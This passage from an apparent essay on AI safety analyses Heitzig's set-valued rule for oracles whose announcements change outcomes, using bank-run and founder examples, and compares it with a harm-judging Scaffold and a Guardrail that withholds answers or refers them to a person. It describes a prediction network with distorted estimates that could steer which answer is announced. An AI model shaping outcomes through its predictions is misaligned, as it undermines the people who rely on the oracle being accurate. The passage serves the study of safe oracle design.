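The method also requires f for answers that nobody has announced. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict the outcome for any hypothetical report, then using a separate search to build the set from its predictions. The network can be trained with an ordinary proper scoring rule, since each prediction is a single probability. But as with the Scientist AI's questions about other possible announcements, outcomes exist only for the reports that readers received, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate outcomes for the others.

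Because of this gap, the network still has some influence over which answer is announced, which the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose the network wrongly estimates that announcing exactly 40 per cent would raise the founder's chance to 85 per cent. The search would then reach the optimistic answers, and the smallest interval would grow from 0.10–0.40 to 0.10–0.90. The founder's chance after the announcement would be 41 per cent, not 22. No outcome would expose the mistake, because 41 per cent lies inside the announced range and nobody ever announces 40 per cent alone. The rule leaves the oracle no choice among answers, but it cannot guarantee that the network's estimates are undistorted. That depends on training that gives the network no incentive to distort them, such as the consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose.

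Designers must also choose the type of set. Using all closed sets, only intervals or only convex shapes gives different answers, and so does using the smallest rule or the even-handed rule. Heitzig regards the choice between those two rules as a real modelling decision and leaves open which is better. Designers make this choice once, in advance and for every question, which leaves much less room for manipulation than choosing afresh each time. It still affects the answer, as the founder's 22 and 41 per cent show.

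Near a dividing line, the answer also depends heavily on the baseline. With no overshoot, the founder would hear "10 to 79 per cent" if the baseline were 0.79, but "81 to 90 per cent" if it were 0.81. An oracle could rarely measure a baseline to within two percentage points.

Heitzig presents the construction as a possible criterion for the Scaffold, in place of the judgement about harm. The construction does not fit directly, because it produces a set and the Scaffold releases one figure. The Guardrail could use sets more easily. If the Predictor gave a range for the risk of harm, the Guardrail could release an answer only when the top of the range was acceptable, and otherwise withhold it or refer it to a person.

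The two approaches differ on whether a rule should depend on what readers want. For the riskier banks mentioned earlier, where repeated corrections lead from a baseline of 0.65 to 0.9, Heitzig's rule would have the newspaper announce a risk of 65 to 90 per cent. If depositors did not overshoot, the actual risk would then be at least 66 per cent. A Scaffold told to avoid bank runs would announce 10 per cent, which would be just as accurate, and nine banks in ten would have no run. Heitzig considers it a strength that the construction does not depend on such differences, because a rule that favours good outcomes requires somebody to decide which outcomes are good. Depositors would probably accept the risk of letting somebody decide, at least on a question as simple as whether they want their bank to survive.
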